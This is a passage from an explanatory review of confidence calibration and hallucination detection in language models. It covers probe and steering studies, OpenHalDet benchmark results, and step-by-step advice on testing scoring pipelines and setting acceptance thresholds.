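Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activations from immediately after it answered, before it had seen the choice to commit or abstain. The classifiers predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. He then shifted the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probability. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so this internal state affects the decision as well as predicting it.

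Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that produce inflated confidence ratings. They replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and traced which components changed the model's preference for high confidence numbers. The search used only cases in which the replacement sharply lowered confidence.

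Replacing the original answer lowered confidence, and a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of this effect. Across three rewordings of the confidence question, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same, though the average effect of replacing the answer varied about threefold. This test covered only one model and one dataset. The components responded little to whether an answer was correct, since replacing the original answer with another plausible wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one.

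Weakening the components improved calibration. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. This is good evidence that the components help cause overconfidence, but weakening them isn't necessarily the best way to correct it. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the interventions in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model's activations contain information about correctness that its stated confidence does not reflect. They trained a linear model, called a probe, to predict from these activations how often the model would solve a question in 50 attempts. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The direction that predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted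 stated confidence, so moving the activations along one would barely change their position along the other.

To correct the ratings, the researchers used the probe to estimate the chance of success on each question and adjusted the activations to bring the stated confidence close to that estimate. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH.

| Model | Original rating | After steering | Reduction |
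|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper summarizes the improvement as four to seven times, but its results range from 3.4 to 10.6 times. Because the target came from the probe, someone with access to the activations could use the probe's estimate without the steering. The probe estimates the chance of solving the question, not whether a particular answer is right.

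### What this implies for prompting alone

Someone who can see only a model's text can't train a probe or adjust activations. These studies suggest that a better-worded confidence question won't recover all the information inside the model, because much of the mechanism behind the rating stays the same when the wording changes.

These findings don't show that prompting is useless, because most of the evidence on mechanisms comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and asking for several guesses did help GPT-3.5 rank its answers. But after a few sensible prompts, adding another source of evidence, such as samples, a second model or a reference text, is probably more useful than continuing to reword the question. A second model isn't fully independent evidence, since Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

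### Why an imperfect score can still be useful

A score can help rank answers even if it doesn't measure correctness directly. Despite the concentrated errors that Althoubi found, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC between 0.805 and 0.956 in the main comparisons. A reviewer who has time to check only 100 of 1,000 answers should find far more errors by starting with the lowest-scoring ones than by choosing at random.

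A low AUROC may also be close to the best possible. On GPQA Diamond, agreement gave Gemma 3 12B an AUROC of 0.605. The model answered 38.6% of the four-option questions correctly, and Althoubi estimates that about 53% of those correct answers were lucky guesses. A confidence score that perfectly measured the model's knowledge would rank the other 47% above every wrong answer but tie the lucky guesses with the wrong answers, so its AUROC would be about $0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735$.

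Confidence scores that rank answers well don't improve every decision. Althoubi used confidence signals to weight the votes of different samples, but this was not significantly better than an ordinary majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

Ranking answers by score also works better for deciding which to check first than for deciding which to skip. In Ding's data, accepting only answers with at least 80% agreement raised accuracy from 58% to 72% for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, but only from 48% to 52% for GPT-4.1. A reviewer who skipped GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would have missed about 71% of its errors.

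## How to test a pipeline and set a threshold

Ding's results for the GPT-4.1 family show that a rule that works for one model can miss most of another model's errors. Finding out how well a pipeline works on a particular task requires running it on graded answers from that task. The steps below are in order because changing something in an early step, such as a prompt, means repeating the later ones.

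### Collect and grade answers from the intended task

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, mainly with four open models. It uses five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100 for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. Self-evaluation is a version of P(True).

| Task | Stated confidence | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | SelfCheckGPT, NLI |
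|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 68.5 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 61.2 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Summaries | 55.9 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| School mathematics | 66.4 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 81.0 |
| Problems using scientific theorems | 63.5 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 52.6 |
| Code | 58.8 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| Tool calls | 54.5 | 62.9 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| Multilingual reading | 51.1 | 50.5 | 73.8 | 66.1 |

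The NLI version was the best of these four on school mathematics but close to chance on theorem problems. Someone who tested it only on trivia or arithmetic would greatly overestimate how well it works on code.

Language matters too. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* compared English with German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from about 77% in English to 28% in Bengali, while the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's word-count version, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, changed by only about 8 points. However, a calibration curve fitted to the English answers may be far too optimistic for the Bengali ones.

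Trained detectors transferred poorly between languages. A classifier trained on the models' activations for English questions about capitals had an average AUROC of about 80 in English but about 52 in Urdu. Including all five languages in the training data raised the Urdu figure to 67.

The grades also need checking. The same study marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, and a manual check found this rule right in more than 95% of cases in English but only a little over 88% in the other languages. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader. On 200 answers, it agreed with two human graders 93% and 90% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (93%). Manually checking a few dozen grades in each language or task should reveal a grader much worse than this.

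The number of answers needed depends on how precise the result has to be. These are the *OpenHalDet* results for SelfCheckGPT-NLI on Llama-3.2-3B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Graded answers | AUROC | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,964 | 84.5 | 82.9 to 86.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 66.3 | 57.5 to 75.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 33 | 52.6 | 30.9 to 76.1 |

A couple of hundred answers are enough to distinguish a good method from a useless one, but not to distinguish two similar methods. When two methods score the same answers, resampling those answers many times and computing the difference in AUROC each time removes some of the noise that the methods share.

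### Fix the prompts, the settings and the direction of the score

Before looking at any results, testers should record the model version, every prompt, the temperature, the number of samples, the comparison method and the judge. They should also record how the software treats unreadable replies and refusals, which *OpenHalDet* leaves out of its results.

The direction of the score should also be fixed before the test, as it must be in a working pipeline. *OpenHalDet* sets each score's direction using the test answers, and none of its reported AUROC values is below 50, so it seems to have flipped any ranking that came out backwards. This makes weak methods look better than they are. With only 33 answers, random scores would have an average AUROC of about 58 after flipping.

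### Measure calibration and discrimination

The next step is to calculate ECE, the Brier score and AUROC on the graded answers for both the pipeline and some simple alternatives. Stated confidence is a natural baseline for a sampling method, and vice versa. The table gives the average AUROC over all 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet* and shows why published rankings can't replace this comparison.

| Model | Stated confidence | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | SelfCheckGPT, NLI |
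|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.99 | 67.19 | 69.25 | 67.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.78 | 69.72 | 71.93 | 69.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.52 | 71.77 | 59.33 | 62.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.83 | 70.59 | 60.40 | 62.21 |

Sampling clearly beat stated confidence on the Llama models but only barely on the Qwen models, where self-evaluation did much better than both. On question answering alone, Qwen3-8B scored 76.85 with self-evaluation and 62.57 with SelfCheckGPT-NLI. The main comparison leaves out SelfCheckGPT's Yes/No prompt, the best version in the 2023 experiment, so these results may understate how well SelfCheckGPT can perform.

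The simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that good values on all three measures aren't enough. It contained 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had its own chance $p$ of a right answer, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. One predictor gave $p$ as its confidence in every answer to a question, and it had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

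We can derive the last figure. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so their scores have density $2p$, while the share of wrong answers with a score below $p$ is $2p - p^2$. The chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one is therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

Such a predictor can help decide which questions a person should check, because it does identify the hard ones, so Xia and colleagues are too harsh in calling it uninformative in practice. But it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. Comparing right and wrong samples within each question tests for this. The simulated predictor gives them equal scores, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

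### Change the wording

Xia and colleagues propose three more tests, none of which needs graded answers:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability** is 1 minus the average standard deviation across samples that express the same answer in different words.
- **Sensitivity** is how much more the confidence differs between two answers with different meanings than between versions of the same answer.

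The stability and sensitivity tests used ten samples per question, and the robustness test used ten prompts. The table averages the results over four question sets and up to 11 models. P(IK) here is a classifier that takes only the model's internal state at the end of the question as input.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
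| P(True) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| P(IK) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence was very steady, partly because it barely changed even when the answer did. A pipeline that always returned 0.9 would get a perfect 1 for robustness and stability, so those two scores mean little without the sensitivity score.

Sensitivity also has a flaw, because it doesn't check the direction of the change. On a question about what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama-3.3-70B gave 100% confidence to the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% to the right one, "concave". This counts as perfect stability and perfect sensitivity.

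Stated confidence depended more on the wording of the confidence question than on the wording of the original question. Its standard deviation was about six times as large when only the confidence prompt changed (0.087, a robustness of 0.913) as when only the answer prompt changed (0.014, a robustness of 0.986). The seven confidence prompts used different scales, asked for "confidence", "certainty" or a probability, or offered a list of phrases. Ratings chosen from the list of phrases agreed least with those from the other versions.

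Averages can also hide large swings. For a question about titanium, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers to all ten answer prompts, but its stated confidence was 100% after five of them and 0% after the other five. Once a pipeline has a threshold, the share of answers that cross it when the prompt's wording changes is a more useful measure. If 10% of answers move from accepted to rejected because "confidence" became "certainty", the threshold applies only to the exact prompt used to set it.

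These tests did not cover sampling methods, because the tests themselves compare several samples. You can still reword the question and rerun a sampling pipeline, but each wording needs a new set of samples.

### Count the cost

*OpenHalDet* timed the methods with Llama-3.2-3B on a data-centre graphics card, using up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. The last column shows the average AUROC on the full versions of those datasets.

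| Method | Extra tokens written per question | Seconds per 100 questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 4.5 | 67.3 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 10.9 | 54.1 |
| Self-evaluation | 68 | 173.9 | 65.8 |
| Word overlap between samples | 224 | 435.3 | 69.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 224 | 441.1 | 69.4 |

Sampling took almost 100 times as long as reading the token probabilities and raised the AUROC by only about two points. Users who can see those probabilities should therefore test them before trying sampling.

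Nearly all the time went into generating the samples. Using the NLI classifier to compare them took only about six seconds more than counting shared words. Once the samples exist, trying several local comparison methods on them takes little extra time, although a large judge model would add much more.

In the short timing runs, token probabilities had an AUROC of 77.3 instead of 67.3. The difference is likely due to the small number of test answers, which is a good reason not to choose a method from a quick trial.

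### Choose a threshold on one set of answers

Suppose a pipeline has scored 200 graded answers, 140 right and 60 wrong. The table shows three possible thresholds, with invented numbers. Coverage is the share of answers the pipeline accepts.

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Share of errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
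| 0.5 | 135 | 40 | 87.5% | 77.1% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 20 | 70% | 85.7% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 5 | 37.5% | 93.3% | 8% |

Reporting only accuracy would hide how many errors the pipeline misses and how many correct answers it sends for review. At a threshold of 0.7, accuracy rises from 70% to 85.7%, but the pipeline still misses a third of the errors, and 20 of the 60 answers it sends to a reviewer were already correct.

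The best threshold depends on how bad an undetected error is compared with the work of checking an answer. If a person checks every rejected answer, and an undetected error is as bad as four checks, the totals for the three thresholds are equivalent to 185, 140 and 145 checks, so 0.7 is slightly better than 0.9. If an error is as bad as ten checks, the totals are 425, 260 and 175, and the strictest threshold, 0.9, is clearly best.

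With well-calibrated scores, there is a shortcut that works like the reward calculation in I-CALM. If an undetected error costs as much as $c$ checks, accepting an answer is cheaper than checking it when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

For $c = 4$ the threshold is 0.75, and for $c = 10$ it is 0.9. Comparing the result with the actual counts is still worthwhile, since calibration is rarely perfect near any one value.

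### Abstaining when the samples disagree

A simple rule for sampling pipelines is to abstain unless at least half the samples agree with the main response. It requires no graded answers to set up, but its strictness depends on the number of samples. A main response that the model gives 40% of the time has a 52% chance of passing with four samples, because two matches are enough. With five samples, it needs three matches, and the chance drops to 32%.

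The effect of abstaining also varies between models. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues had models abstain on TriviaQA questions when their sampled answers disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right, ordinary reply | Wrong, ordinary reply | Right, with abstention | Wrong, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 22.0 | 74.0 | 11.3 |
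| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 | 21.4 | 32.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 | 40.5 | 14.8 | 1.7 |

Gemma lost about half of its errors and few right answers, while Qwen2.5-3B lost nearly all its errors but also almost three quarters of its right answers. Altinisik and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to check consistency reliably, and suggest that a more capable judge may be needed. A rule such as "half the samples" is therefore a starting point, and a different cut-off may work better on the graded answers.

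### Confirm the threshold on another set

The threshold that performs best on one set of answers does so partly by chance. To estimate its performance fairly, testers should apply it, unchanged, to a second set of answers that wasn't used to choose the prompts, the calibration curve or the threshold. All samples and rewordings of one question should go into the same set, or the second set will contain near-copies of items in the first.

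Suppose the second set also has 200 answers and gives the same counts as the 0.7 row. The accuracy of accepted answers is again 85.7%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 91%. The share of errors let through is less certain, between about 23% and 46%, because the set contains only 60 errors. Someone who needs at least 85% accuracy doesn't yet have good evidence that the pipeline achieves it, and would need to grade more answers or choose a stricter threshold.

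Confirming a very low error rate takes many more answers. If a pipeline accepts $n$ answers and none is wrong, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$, so showing that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong takes about 300 accepted answers with no errors.

If the threshold fails on the second set and is adjusted using that set, the set becomes part of the fitting data, so testing the new threshold requires fresh answers.

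### How well the evidence covers current models

None of these four studies tested a leading model of late 2026. *OpenHalDet* covers only open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The newest closed model that Xia and colleagues scored was GPT-4o, and the largest models in the other two studies have 70 and 12 billion parameters. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, but not on its own answers.

Results for small models may not carry over to larger ones. *OpenHalDet* tested both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 61 for the smaller model and 71 for the larger one, while that of SelfCheckGPT-NLI was 67 for the smaller model and 65 for the larger one. With the larger model, stated confidence beat both versions of SelfCheckGPT on five of the seven datasets.

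More accurate models are also harder to test. If a model gets 97% of questions right, 200 graded answers contain only about six errors, and an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.1. With the 60 errors in the example above, the standard error would be between 0.03 and 0.04. Adding harder questions produces errors faster, which helps when comparing how well methods rank answers, but the calibration curve and the threshold still have to come from the mix of questions that users will ask.
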